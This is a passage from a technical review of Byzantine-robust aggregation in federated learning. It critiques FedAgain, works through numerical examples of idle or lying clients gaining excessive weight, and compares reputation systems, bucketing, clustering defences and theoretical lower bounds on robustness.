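The researchers attribute the results on C to each client having few images per class when the data is split among 20 clients. That could explain why both methods got worse, but not why FedAgain lost more. One possible reason is that a poor shared model gives every client a high loss, which makes differences in E_k a weaker sign of image quality. The comparison across network sizes is also inexact, since 30% of five clients is 1.5, and it did not include the median or Bulyan.

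On CIFAR-10, FedAgain's advantage over FedAvg grew as corruption increased, and on MNIST both stayed above 99.1%. These tests compared FedAgain only with FedAvg.

Neither paper tests the formula without E_k or without D_k, so the gains over FedAvg might come from the error signal, from cancelling the length of the updates, or from ignoring how much data each client holds. In the 2026 study, the researchers state that they corrupted only the training images, but each client measures E_k on validation images. If those stayed clean, E_k could not detect the corruption directly.

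Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues call the affected clients "Byzantine" and refer to corrupted gradient updates, but the only procedure they describe is degrading images. The 2025 study also used only degraded images. Neither study tested an adaptive attack, so the results apply to low-quality clients that train normally and report their errors truthfully.

### Does the median need to know the number of attackers?

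Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues acknowledge that the median often did slightly better than FedAgain. They still prefer FedAgain for practical use because, they say, the median requires the server to know how many clients are Byzantine. This claim is mistaken, since their own definition of FedMedian takes the middle value of each parameter and has no setting for the number of attackers.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) also defines the median without an attacker count, and the field overview *Federated Learning* (2021) states that median aggregation does not require knowing the fraction of unreliable clients.

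The objection does apply to Bulyan, which requires 4b + 3 clients to tolerate b attackers and so can handle only one among ten. The tests with 30% and 40% of clients corrupted had three and four bad clients, for which Bulyan would need 15 and 19 clients, so its drop to 64.58% occurred well outside the conditions its guarantee covers. Malkani puts the typical size of a real medical network at three to six hospitals, too few for Bulyan to tolerate even one attacker.

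Without this objection, the case for FedAgain over the median is weak. The median was more accurate in four of the six rows of the table, and it does not rely on anything clients report about themselves.

### How a useless client can get most of the weight

FedAgain gives its highest possible score, 1 / ε, to any client whose reconstruction error or distance is zero. With the 2026 value of ε = 0.001, that score is 1,000. This follows from the published formula, but neither paper tests it experimentally.

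Suppose nine clients each have E_k · D_k = 0.2, as the first client does in the researchers' own example. Each has a score of 1 / 0.201, or 4.98, which makes 44.8 in total. The tenth client is idle and returns the shared model unchanged, so D_k = 0 and its score is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. Its trust weight is

1,000 / (1,000 + 44.8) = 0.957

or about 96%. If the other nine send +1, the mean is only 0.04. Training would need about 23 rounds to move as far as it would in one round without the idle client. Plain averaging would give a mean of 0.9.

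This can happen without an attacker, for example if a hospital's training program crashes and sends back the model it received. If the honest clients' products were 2 instead of 0.2, the idle client would get more than 99% of the weight. The problem fades only when the honest products shrink to about the size of ε. At 0.001, for example, the idle client's share is 18%.

A client that lies about its error can do far more harm, because the server cannot verify E_k. If a client reports E_k = 0, its score is 1,000 whatever update it sends. With the same nine honest clients, an attacker that sends −20 moves the mean to −19.1, compared with −1.1 under plain averaging, so FedAgain is much worse than no defence against this attack. Even a client that reports half its true error roughly doubles its influence on the model.

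FedAvg has a similar weakness because it relies on dataset sizes that clients report themselves. FedAgain ignores dataset sizes, but its server must trust another number that clients report. In one passage of the 2026 paper, clients also send D_k to the server, but in the algorithm the server calculates it. Only the server-side calculation is safe, because a client that reports its own D_k could claim a distance of zero.

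### Possible repairs

Neither FedAgain paper tests a fix, but parts of other methods could help. The table applies some of them to the same ten clients and shows the mean update, which should be close to +1. All the figures are calculated rather than measured in experiments.

| Rule | Tenth client is idle | Tenth client reports zero error and sends −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.90 | −1.10 |
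| FedAgain as published | 0.04 | −19.10 |
| ε raised to 0.1 | 0.75 | −4.25 |
| D_k set to at least half the round's median | 0.82 | −19.10 |
| E_k and D_k both set to at least half their medians | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Updates clipped at twice the median length | 0.04 | −1.87 |
| No trust weight above 1/7 | 0.86 | −2.00 |
| Clipping and the limit of 1/7 together | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Increasing ε is the simplest change, but it also shrinks real differences between clients. With ε = 0.1, the ratio in the example falls from 1.5 to 1.33. A floor on D_k handles the idle client but not the lying one, so the server would need floors on both signals. These floors depend on medians, which are reliable only if most clients are honest.

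Clipping at twice the median length comes from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026). Its server weights updates by reputation and amount of data, and clips even those from clients with a high reputation. *FLARE* (2025) also combines reputation weights with clipping. In FedAgain, clipping limits the length of a lying client's update but leaves the client with 96% of the weight, so the mean is still negative.

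A cap on each client's weight addresses that. The value of 1/7 follows a rule in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), which sets the cap at 1 / (n − b) for n clients, of which b may be malicious. Here n is 10 and b is 3. The server therefore has to guess the number of attackers, which FedAgain was supposed to make unnecessary. A cap also helps less against a group, since three lying clients could take 1/7 each and together hold 43% of the weight.

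Replacing the weighted average with a weighted median would not be enough. Malkani shows that a client with more than half of the total weight determines the weighted median by itself. In one of the medical datasets, one centre held 53.4% of the training images, so it determined the median when the server weighted clients by the amount of data they held. An idle client with 96% of the trust would also determine the median.

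The method of Parsa and colleagues, FedLAW, also uses losses that clients report, but a false report gains less. The server first makes a trial update, sends the resulting model to the clients, and collects their losses and gradients on it. It then adjusts the weight a_k of each client:

a_k + αβ · (g_k · ḡ) − β · f_k

Here g_k is the client's gradient before the trial update, ḡ is the weighted average of all clients' gradients after it, f_k is the reported loss, and α and β are step sizes. The server keeps the clients with the highest values and rescales their weights so that they sum to 1 and none exceeds the cap. A client that reports zero instead of its true loss gains only β · f_k in a round, whereas in FedAgain its score rises to 1 / ε. The middle term penalises a reversed gradient, which FedAgain does not account for.

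Parsa and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious. The attackers reversed their gradients, added a little noise and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. Their trust weights still fell to almost zero in about 28 rounds, compared with 22 when they reported the average honest loss. The researchers did not test larger understatements, which they expect a separate filter for suspiciously low losses to catch. A similar filter in FedAgain would catch a report of exactly zero, but not one slightly below the honest values.

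A gentler formula would also reduce what a client gains by lying, but it would give weaker protection. FedNolowe lowers a client's weight linearly as its loss rises. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) reports a test with five clients, three of them unreliable, in which FedNolowe's weights were 0.23, 0.23, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.18. Even the three lowest add up to 0.55, compared with 0.60 under equal weights, so the method hardly reduced the unreliable clients' influence.

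The server could avoid relying on self-reported errors by testing each client's model on images the server holds. To detect a model that has learned to reconstruct blurred images, the server would have to include such images in the test and treat unusually low error on them as a warning sign. The test images would also have to resemble the clients' data, a requirement that also limits FLTrust. Neither FedAgain paper tries this approach.

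*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) tests such a replacement for the amount of data. The server uses the gradients each client uploads to estimate how many examples that client used. When clients misreported their data, this improved the shared model's performance by an average of 3.17% over four other aggregation methods. The same approach might not work for E_k, because an update may reveal less about the error that the shared model made on private images before training.

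## Should a client's past behaviour count?

FedAgain calculates every trust weight from scratch each round, so a hospital that has sent good updates for months has no advantage over a newcomer. Other servers keep a record of each client's past behaviour, often called its reputation.

### What memory adds

A score from a single round is noisy. It depends on the order in which the client worked through its data and, if the score compares clients, on which others the server happened to pick. A running average smooths out these fluctuations:

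C_t = (1 − ρ) · C_{t−1} + ρ · A_t

Here A_t is the client's score in the current round, C_{t−1} is its previous average, and ρ is the memory rate, between 0 and 1. A lower ρ gives past rounds more weight. If scores vary independently from round to round, the average's standard deviation is √(ρ / (2 − ρ)) times that of a single score, or one third of it when ρ = 0.2.

Averaging a client's scores over many rounds removes only chance variation. A hospital with rare cases may score badly in every round, and a long record would then only strengthen the mistaken conclusion that it is a malicious or low-quality client.

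The server also needs a rule for rejected updates. One option is to count a rejection as a score of zero. With ρ = 0.2, a client's average of 0.50 then falls to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.26 after three rejections. If the client's next three updates are acceptable and score 0.50 each, its average rises to 0.38.

### Trust relative to the other clients

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning*, use this average as one part of a trust score. Their server holds 1,000 labelled images. It applies each client's update to the shared model separately and records the change in accuracy, g_k. An honest client with unusual data may lower accuracy on its own even if its update helps once averaged, so the server compares g_k with the round's median instead of with zero:

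z_k = (g_k − median) / s

The scale s is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. It matches the standard deviation for normally distributed values, but a few extreme values barely affect it. A logistic function then turns z_k into a score A_k between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a client at the median.

A second score measures the quality of the update itself:

D_k = ((1 + cos) / 2) · exp(−max(0, r − 1.5))

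Here cos is the cosine between the update and the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates, and r is the update's length divided by the median length. An update with cos = 0.2 and r = 2.5 scores 0.6 × 0.37, or about 0.22.

The server rejects an update if z_k is below −3.5 or D_k is below 0.55. To pass the second limit, an update of ordinary length needs a cosine of at least 0.1 with the median. An update at a right angle to the median scores 0.5, so the server rejects it. An honest client that holds different classes from the others could easily send such an update.

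The server combines the accepted updates with a trimmed mean, weighted by trust:

T_k = 0.40 · A_k + 0.20 · C_k + 0.30 · D_k + 0.10 · U_k

U_k is the share of the last ten rounds in which the server picked the client. A client gets a small bonus when its A_k is above its own recent average, and its trust falls by about 2% for each round it sits out.

Past behaviour matters little in this formula. Three rejections reduce C_k from 0.50 to 0.26, which lowers the client's trust by only 0.05, and the decision to reject an update depends only on the current round. Trust lost during an absence has no lasting effect either, because the server recalculates T_k when the client returns.

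Shrestha and Joshi tested the method on MNIST with 50 clients over 100 rounds, with ten clients taking part in each round. A fifth of the clients changed every label to the next digit throughout training. The table gives averages over five runs for Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 and 0.1.

| Method | Accuracy (0.5) | Accuracy (0.1) | Malicious updates accepted (0.5 / 0.1) | Honest updates accepted (0.5 / 0.1) |
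|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8% | 79.6% | all | all |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% | all | all |
| Weighting by A_k alone | 98.4% | 96.5% | all | all |
| Weighting by T_k | 98.4% | 96.4% | all | all |
| T_k with rejection | 98.4% | 95.3% | 4% / 11% | 90% / 77% |

Weighting by the current round's A_k alone worked as well as weighting by T_k, so these results don't support counting a client's past behaviour. The attackers flipped labels in every round, and a test on images from the same dataset was enough to expose them each time.

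Remembering clients' past behaviour might have helped in rounds with unusually many attackers. If the server picks ten of 50 clients at random and ten of the 50 are malicious, attackers make up at least half of those picked in about 1.8% of rounds. The median then no longer represents the honest clients, but a record of earlier rounds could still help identify them.

Rejecting updates lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point on the most uneven data, where the server rejected 23% of the honest updates. Shrestha and Joshi still see a use for rejection in systems that pay or credit clients for every accepted update, since an attacker whose update was accepted with a low weight would still collect the reward.

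### Several signals in one reputation

*FLARE* combines three scores into a reputation for each client. The first measures how closely a client's update follows the direction of its own earlier updates. The second measures how far the update lies from the round's mean, with the difference in each parameter divided by that parameter's standard deviation. The third depends on how often the client takes part and how steady its response times are. The server gives more weight to whichever score has best separated trusted clients from suspicious ones.

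It then clips every update to the median length and weights it by the client's reputation and amount of data. It excludes clients whose reputation is below half of a threshold. The threshold rises as the model converges and falls when many clients look suspicious.

Two of these scores can mislead the server. A client that flips the sign of every update can still score well for consistency with its own past updates, and a clinic with an unreliable internet connection loses reputation even if its data are excellent.

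After each round, reputation rises by 0.05 for good behaviour and falls by 0.15 for suspicious behaviour, so that clients lose trust faster than they gain it. In the published algorithm, however, the server recalculates reputation from the three scores whenever a client takes part. This overwrites the earlier changes, so they can affect only which clients the server picks. The stated aim is to let clients recover, but a client below half the threshold loses another 0.15 every round, even if the server did not pick it, so an excluded client may be unable to recover.

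The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, for 200 rounds. With 20% of the clients sending noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.6%. Removing the decay of reputation lowered it to 83.6%, and removing graded weights lowered it to 79.9%. These differences suggest that both parts help. However, removing the noise that clients add for privacy also lowered accuracy, to 85.9%, when one would expect it to rise.

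The detection scores are also hard to interpret. The F1 score on MNIST is 0.958 with no attack, although F1 is not meaningful when there are no attackers to detect. A client's long record is also of little use if the attacker looks normal in every round. Under ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), in which attackers keep their changes within the normal spread of honest updates, the F1 score was 0.863 on MNIST but only 0.226 on SVHN and 0.293 on CIFAR-10.

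### Learning when to trust

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, trains a neural network to decide when a client's trust should change. The server measures the cosine between the client's model and the shared model, the difference between the client's length and the median length, and the effect on accuracy on a small validation set. It combines these signals into an anomaly score a and updates the client's trust by multiplication:

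new trust = old trust · (1 − 0.3 · a + 0.2 · c)

where c measures how useful the client's contribution was. If both run from 0 to 1, three of the worst possible rounds reduce trust from 1 to 0.34, and the client needs six perfect rounds to regain it.

The server also keeps a running probability that each client is malicious. The network uses these probabilities and the signals to raise, lower or hold each client's trust. Its training reward depends partly on whether it penalises the right clients and on how often a backdoor succeeds. A real server has neither piece of information, so it would have to train the network in a simulation, as with AdaAggRL.

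Palit tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five per round, and 20% attackers who planted a backdoor. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose to 62%, but the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% to 43%. In a comparison of learning methods, the detector's AUC for telling attackers from honest clients averaged 0.53, where guessing would give 0.5.

The learned policy was far more accurate than one that changed trust at random, which reached 16%. However, random changes to trust can themselves ruin training, and Palit does not compare the policy with FedAvg or the median. According to the appendix, malicious clients were assigned in each round. If different clients attacked in different rounds, a client's past behaviour would have been a poor guide, which might explain the weak detection.

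### Watching the loss

FL-LTD, the method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, uses only the training loss ℓ that each client reports. The server calculates the relative change since the previous round:

|ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}| / (ℓ_{t−1} + ε)

The server flags a client if its loss changes very sharply, or if the loss barely changes while still high. A large jump may indicate an attack, and a loss that stays high may mean that the client isn't training. When the server flags a client, it sets a counter to a fixed number M and reduces the client's weight. The counter falls by one in each round without a new flag, and the client regains its full weight when the counter reaches zero.

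This lets an honest client return after a single jump in loss. But if a hospital has difficult images, its loss may level off at a high value. The server would then flag the hospital in every round, so the counter would never run out.

The test used non-IID MNIST data, five clients and 20 rounds. One client behaved normally, then began to manipulate its reported loss. FL-LTD reached an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.41 for FedAvg. This gap is puzzling because FedAvg ignores reported losses, so a false report alone could not have harmed it. The attacker must also have sent a harmful update, or FedAvg did badly for another reason. An attacker could also report a smoothly falling loss, which the server cannot check.

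### Letting quality matter less over time

Wu, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity*, change how much quality counts as training proceeds. Their method, FedQual, is for honest clients whose labels differ in quality. Each label is a distribution, such as the share of annotators who see anger or fear in a face, and it is more reliable when more people have contributed. The server gives client k a weight proportional to

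n_k · q_k^(1 − ρ_t)

where n_k is the amount of data and q_k is a quality score, such as the number of annotators. The annealing factor ρ_t rises from 0 towards 1 during training, so quality matters most at the start and only quantity matters at the end.

Suppose one client has 1,000 images with two annotators each, and another has 250 images with eight each. At ρ_t = 0, each client has a score of 2,000 and gets half the weight. The client with more images gets 67% at ρ_t = 0.5 and 80% at ρ_t = 1.

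Wu and colleagues argue that poorly labelled clients become more reliable during training, because FedQual also pulls their local models towards the shared model's predictions. Relying on this would be dangerous with malicious clients, since an attacker with plenty of data would gain influence by waiting. FLARE instead becomes stricter as the model converges.

In a test on image-quality ratings, the gap between predicted and true distributions (measured by KL divergence, where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.252 for FedAvg. It fell to 0.154 with the local correction and to 0.116 when the server's weighting was added. Weighting by quality without the local correction gave 0.440, worse than FedAvg, although it did better than FedAvg on facial emotions. No test compares annealing with a fixed quality weight, so the benefit of changing the weights over time is unknown.

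### How long should the server remember?

Giving more weight to a client's past scores reduces noise, but the average then takes longer to reflect a change in behaviour. Suppose a client has an average score of 0.9 and then begins to send updates that score 0.1. The table shows how long the average takes to fall below 0.5 if the server picks the client in one round out of five.

| Memory rate ρ | Noise left, compared with a single score | Bad updates until the average is below 0.5 | Rounds this takes |
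|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 2 | about 10 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4 | about 20 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 14 | about 70 |

With the longest memory, an attacker could build up trust and then exploit it for about 70 rounds. A long memory also hurts honest clients. A hospital that replaces a faulty camera would wait just as long for its average to rise from 0.1 to above 0.5, and one whose patients change might be trusted less for months because its updates no longer match its record. None of the experiments above includes an honest client whose data change, so the size of this harm is unknown.

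Counting only recent rounds avoids these delays, but an offence soon stops counting against the client. One compromise is to use the lower of the running average and the current score. A client's good record then cannot offset a bad update that the server has noticed, though an honest client that loses trust still has to wait to regain it.

Attackers that alternate between good and bad behaviour are the hardest test of a reputation system. *FLARE* tested such attackers, which attacked 30% of the time and behaved honestly otherwise. If reputation depended only on the steps of +0.05 for an honest round and −0.15 for an attack, and the server noticed every attack, a client that attacked in three rounds out of ten would lose 0.10 overall. A client that attacked in only two would gain 0.10. The tested attackers were therefore just above the break-even rate of one attack in four rounds.

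*FLARE* reports F1 scores against them of 0.916 on MNIST, 0.889 on SVHN and 0.787 on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0%, close to the 88.6% under constant noise. Clients that attacked less often might have been harder to detect, but they would also have done less damage.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with changing attackers without keeping any record of them. It requires at least two clients known to be honest. In each round, the server reduces every update to the two numbers that best capture the differences between clients, then groups updates that are close together. The distance between two of the known honest clients sets the threshold for grouping. The server keeps the group nearest to the known honest clients, then runs a second pass to recover honest updates just outside it.

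The tests used 20 clients on CIFAR-10, and each attacker decided independently in every round whether to poison its update or send a genuine one. Plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy without an attack. When up to 10% of the clients could use the "A Little Is Enough" attack, EnCAgg reached 81.0%, FLTrust 56.5% and the median 31.9%. At up to 60%, EnCAgg reached 80.7%, while FLTrust fell to 20.2% and the other defences to about 17%.

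These results show that a server can cope with changing attackers without a record of their past behaviour, if it has honest clients to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues did not test a reputation system, so such a record might still help. EnCAgg also never rechecks whether the known honest clients are still reliable. If one of their cameras failed halfway through training, the server would go on using that client's updates as a reference.

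## How can the server tell an unusual honest client from a bad one?

EnCAgg compares clients with a few that the server already knows are honest. Without such outside knowledge, no rule can always tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one, because both can send the same updates.

### Identical messages, different right answers

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter, w. Each client's loss is ½(w − c)², where c is the best value for its own data. For seven clients c is 0, and for the other three it is 1. If all ten are honest, w = 0.3 minimizes the average loss. If the three are malicious, the server should count only the other seven, and the right answer is 0.

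Malicious clients can train exactly as honest clients with c = 1 would. The server receives the same messages whether the three clients are malicious or honest, so its rule must produce the same model. A result of 0 is correct if they are malicious but wrong by 0.3 if they are honest. A result of 0.15 is wrong by 0.15 in either case, and any other value has a larger error in one of them.

A record of past behaviour doesn't help, because the three clients behave the same way in every round. FedREDefense would accept them in both cases, since their updates come from real training. Self-reported errors don't help either, because a malicious client can report the same errors an honest one would.

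Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a general theorem. Let g_i be the gradient of honest client i's loss and ḡ the average of these gradients over the set H of honest clients. The theorem assumes a limit ζ² on how much the honest clients differ:

(1 / |H|) · Σ_{i∈H} ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ ζ²

If δ is the share of malicious clients, then for any training algorithm there are clients for which the final model has

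‖ḡ‖² ≥ C · δ · ζ²

where C is a fixed constant. At the best model for the honest clients, ḡ would be zero. The unavoidable squared error therefore doubles when the share of malicious clients doubles, and it quadruples when honest clients are twice as far apart. More training doesn't reduce it.

In the ten-client example, the length of ḡ is the distance from the right answer. The proof uses C = ¼, and the example satisfies the assumption with ζ² = 0.3, so the bound is ¼ × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0225, or 0.15².

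### Later bounds

In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) divide the error into a part that shrinks with more computation and a part that never disappears. The permanent part is at least of order √(ρδ) · ζ, where ρ measures how strongly the server's combining rule reacts to differences between updates. Their methods reach this limit for non-convex problems, which include neural networks. They say the same holds for strongly convex problems, but their table shows an extra factor there, which is large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

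A fixed limit ζ² is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest clients whose gradients are w and 0. Their average squared distance from the mean gradient is w²/4, which grows without limit as w moves away from zero. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the differences grow with the average gradient:

(1 / |H|) · Σ_{i∈H} ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

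G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. With f malicious clients among n, the final loss can exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

(1 / 8μ) · G² · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. With four malicious clients among 20, the last fraction is 0.33 if B² = 0 and 1 if B² = 2. At B² = 3 the denominator reaches zero and no algorithm can guarantee anything. In general, this happens when the malicious share reaches 1 / (2 + B²), which may be well below one half.

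Allouah and colleagues also saw an early breakdown in practice. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and added attackers that flipped the signs of their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median all failed once there were four attackers, just over a quarter of all clients. One digit per client is an extreme split, but the result shows that a guarantee that holds for up to half the clients being attackers can't be relied on in such cases.

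More data can help with part of the problem. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, show that in linear regression B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples that each client uses per round. With enough examples, training can therefore tolerate any malicious share below one half. But the error still contains a term proportional to

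κ · Γ

where Γ is the average squared distance between the honest clients' true parameters and κ, for the best combining rules, is of the order of the malicious share. Extra data reduces noise but cannot make two different hospitals alike.

This is consistent with the earlier breakdown result. Allouah and colleagues' worst case needs clients whose losses curve by different amounts. Toso and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every honest client's inputs have the same variances and are uncorrelated. A children's hospital and a hospital for adults would probably violate that assumption. Toso and colleagues' proof also needs new examples in every round, which a client with a fixed archive of images can't supply.

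The limit disappears if a single model is best for every honest client. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a large enough network may fit all the clients' data at once, so all honest gradients approach zero together and attacks become easier to see. In their experiments, B² fell as they enlarged the network. However, for the geometric median with 10% attackers, their guarantee holds only if B² is below about 0.01. A larger network also cannot resolve a real conflict, such as two hospitals that give the same image different labels.

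### Bucketing

Median-type rules can fail well before they reach these limits. If six clients send +1 and five send −1, the mean is 0.09 but the median is 1, so the rule ignores five honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, which makes the inputs more alike before the server applies a robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random and divides them into buckets of s updates each.
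2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies Krum, a median or another robust rule to the bucket averages.

With s = 2, the median of the buckets in this example is 0 in 87% of shuffles and 0.5 in the rest. The shuffle changes every round, so no honest client is disadvantaged every time.

Averaging client updates in buckets of size s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but one malicious client can spoil its bucket's average. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which up to five (38%) are spoiled. Buckets of three give nine averages, of which five, a majority, could be spoiled. The server therefore has to estimate the number of attackers to choose s safely.

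Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing on MNIST, sorting the images by digit before dividing them among the clients. The test without attackers used 20 clients and a dataset in which each digit was rarer than the one before. In the mimic attack, five of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates, which gave that client's data too much influence. The table shows accuracy with s = 2.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
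|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a mimicking client as indistinguishable from an honest one. A filter against identical updates, such as the one in Wan and colleagues' defence, would catch exact copies, but attackers could evade it by adding a little noise to each copy.

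An attacker can look more normal than the honest clients. In another test, two of 20 clients flipped labels but had access to images of every digit, while each honest client held only a small part of the sorted dataset. Krum without bucketing almost always selected one of the two attackers, probably because their updates were closest to the centre of the group. With bucketing, it selected clients more evenly.

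Bucketing doesn't remove the basic conflict. In the ten-client example with buckets of two, the median is 0.5 in two thirds of shuffles and 0 in the rest, so with small steps the model settles near 0.33. That is almost perfect if the three unusual clients are honest, but slightly worse than plain averaging if they are malicious. Under Karimireddy and colleagues' formula for the bucket size s, buckets of two are too large when 30% of clients may be malicious.

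*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the ten-client example with f = 3, the seven common clients stay at 0, while each unusual client averages three ones and four zeros and moves to 0.43. The median of the mixed updates is 0, which is right if the three unusual clients are malicious and wrong by 0.3 if they are honest. Both methods are proven to have error of the best possible order, yet they favour opposite answers in this example.

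### What happens to rare data

The no-attack accuracies understate the harm to rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that models trained with the rules that scored below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits. The model trained with the median therefore failed to learn at least seven digits, yet its accuracy was 80%. The test images must have been as unevenly distributed as the training images, because a model that recognizes only three of ten equally common digits would score about 30%.

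The false-exclusion rate, the share of honest updates that the server rejects, is a more direct measure than accuracy. In Shrestha and Joshi's tests, it rose from 10% to 23% when the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.5 to 0.1. But an average rate doesn't show which clients are affected. Among 100 honest clients, a rate of 1% can mean that each client misses one round in a hundred or that a single client misses every round. FedCLEAN's rate is under 1%, but the same few clients could still account for most of the exclusions. A useful test would report exclusions for each client and accuracy for each class.

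### FLGuard and the larger cluster

Some methods divide the updates into two clusters and discard the smaller one. *FLGuard* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) does this without trusted data or an estimate of the number of attackers, but it assumes attackers are a minority.

The server shortens each update to 3,072 numbers in two ways. One version keeps the parameters that vary most between clients, and the other keeps a random selection. For each version, the server trains an encoder by contrastive learning. It makes two slightly noisy copies of every update and trains the encoder to place copies of the same update close together and copies of different updates far apart. It repeats this training every five rounds on recent updates.

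The server then reduces each encoded update to two numbers and splits the clients into two clusters. It accepts only clients that fall in the larger cluster under both encoders. In the ten-client example, FLGuard would presumably keep the seven clients at 0, whether or not the other three were honest.

Because two clusters always form, the server must exclude at least one client in every round. FLGuard measures the distance between clusters by their closest members, which tends to leave a single outlier in its own cluster. The server may therefore exclude few honest clients, but they would be the most unusual ones.

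Lee and colleagues tested two non-IID datasets in which 20% of the clients were malicious. For MNIST, they sent half of each digit's images to one group of clients and spread the rest over the other nine groups, so about half of a client's images showed the same digit. For FEMNIST, 60 of the 3,400 writers took part in each round. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the lowest accuracy across 27 attack settings.

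| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, lowest under attack | FEMNIST, no attack | FEMNIST, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLGuard | 96.8% | 94.4% | 84.7% | 81.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 96.0% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 49.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% | 4.9% |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 4.5% |

FLGuard's worst results are far better than the other methods' worst results. Without attacks, FedAvg reached 97.2% on MNIST and 84.1% on FEMNIST, so FLGuard lost little accuracy by comparison. Lee and colleagues attribute FLGuard's small lead over FedAvg on FEMNIST to the removal of malicious clients, but that test had no malicious clients, so chance is a more likely explanation.

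These results don't show that FLGuard treats unusual clients well. Lee and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly excludes honest clients, and in both datasets many clients hold examples of each class, so others can make up for a client that the server excludes.

### Information from outside the updates

A server with trusted data that covers rare cases can check whether an unusual update agrees with real examples. In the ten-client example, trusted data with the right mix would point towards 0.3, while trusted data from only the common group would point towards 0 and make the bias worse.

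Lee and colleagues tested trusted data by including FLTrust in their comparison, with a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the overall training data. FLTrust's accuracy on FEMNIST still fell below 15% in 12 of the 27 attack settings. One of these was simple sign-flipping, which FLTrust should resist, so its reference update probably differed too much from the updates of many honest clients. The comparison reports only overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether adding rare examples to the root dataset would protect a minority client.

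### Separate models for different clients

The lower bounds apply when all clients share one model. If each client in the ten-client example could have its own w, seven would choose 0 and three would choose 1, and the server would not need to decide which group was right. Malicious clients would spoil only their own models.

Full separation gives up the benefit of learning together, so a compromise is to share part of the model and keep a separate part for each client. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) analyses this setup, where the server applies a robust rule to what clients send for the shared part. Its proof still has to account for differences between honest clients in the shared part, so personalisation reduces the conflict but may not end it. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how well a hospital with rare patients would do in practice.

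### Lower weights in place of exclusion

A soft weight can limit the worst mistake. If each of the three unusual clients gets 41% of the weight of a common client, the result is

(3 × 0.41) / (7 + 3 × 0.41) = 0.15

which is the best possible compromise between the two cases. If the server has reason to think that the three are malicious with probability p, the value with the lowest expected squared error is 0.3 · (1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is 0.27, close to plain averaging. The updates cannot supply p, so it has to come from knowledge about the clients.

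Researchers have tested soft weights more than the other replies. Centred clipping, the most accurate robust rule in Karimireddy and colleagues' table, starts from a guess v of the average update and limits how far any client can pull the result away from it:

v + (1 / n) · Σ_k (Δ_k − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δ_k − v‖)

τ is the clipping radius. An update within τ of the guess counts in full, and one 3τ away counts for a third. Without attackers, this rule preserved the rare digits that the medians lost. The radius may have been large enough to leave most honest updates unchanged, which would make the rule almost the same as averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend the method for practical use, but a good radius depends on how much honest clients differ, and they leave choosing it automatically to future work.

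Soft weights do not always help unusual clients. When each client had two main types of kidney stone, FedAgain was no more accurate than FedAvg. Learned weights have the same limit as fixed ones. Parsa and colleagues split their method's error into a part caused by random sampling of the data and a part caused by differences between clients. The second part would remain even if clients used all their data in each step.

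### Asking the client

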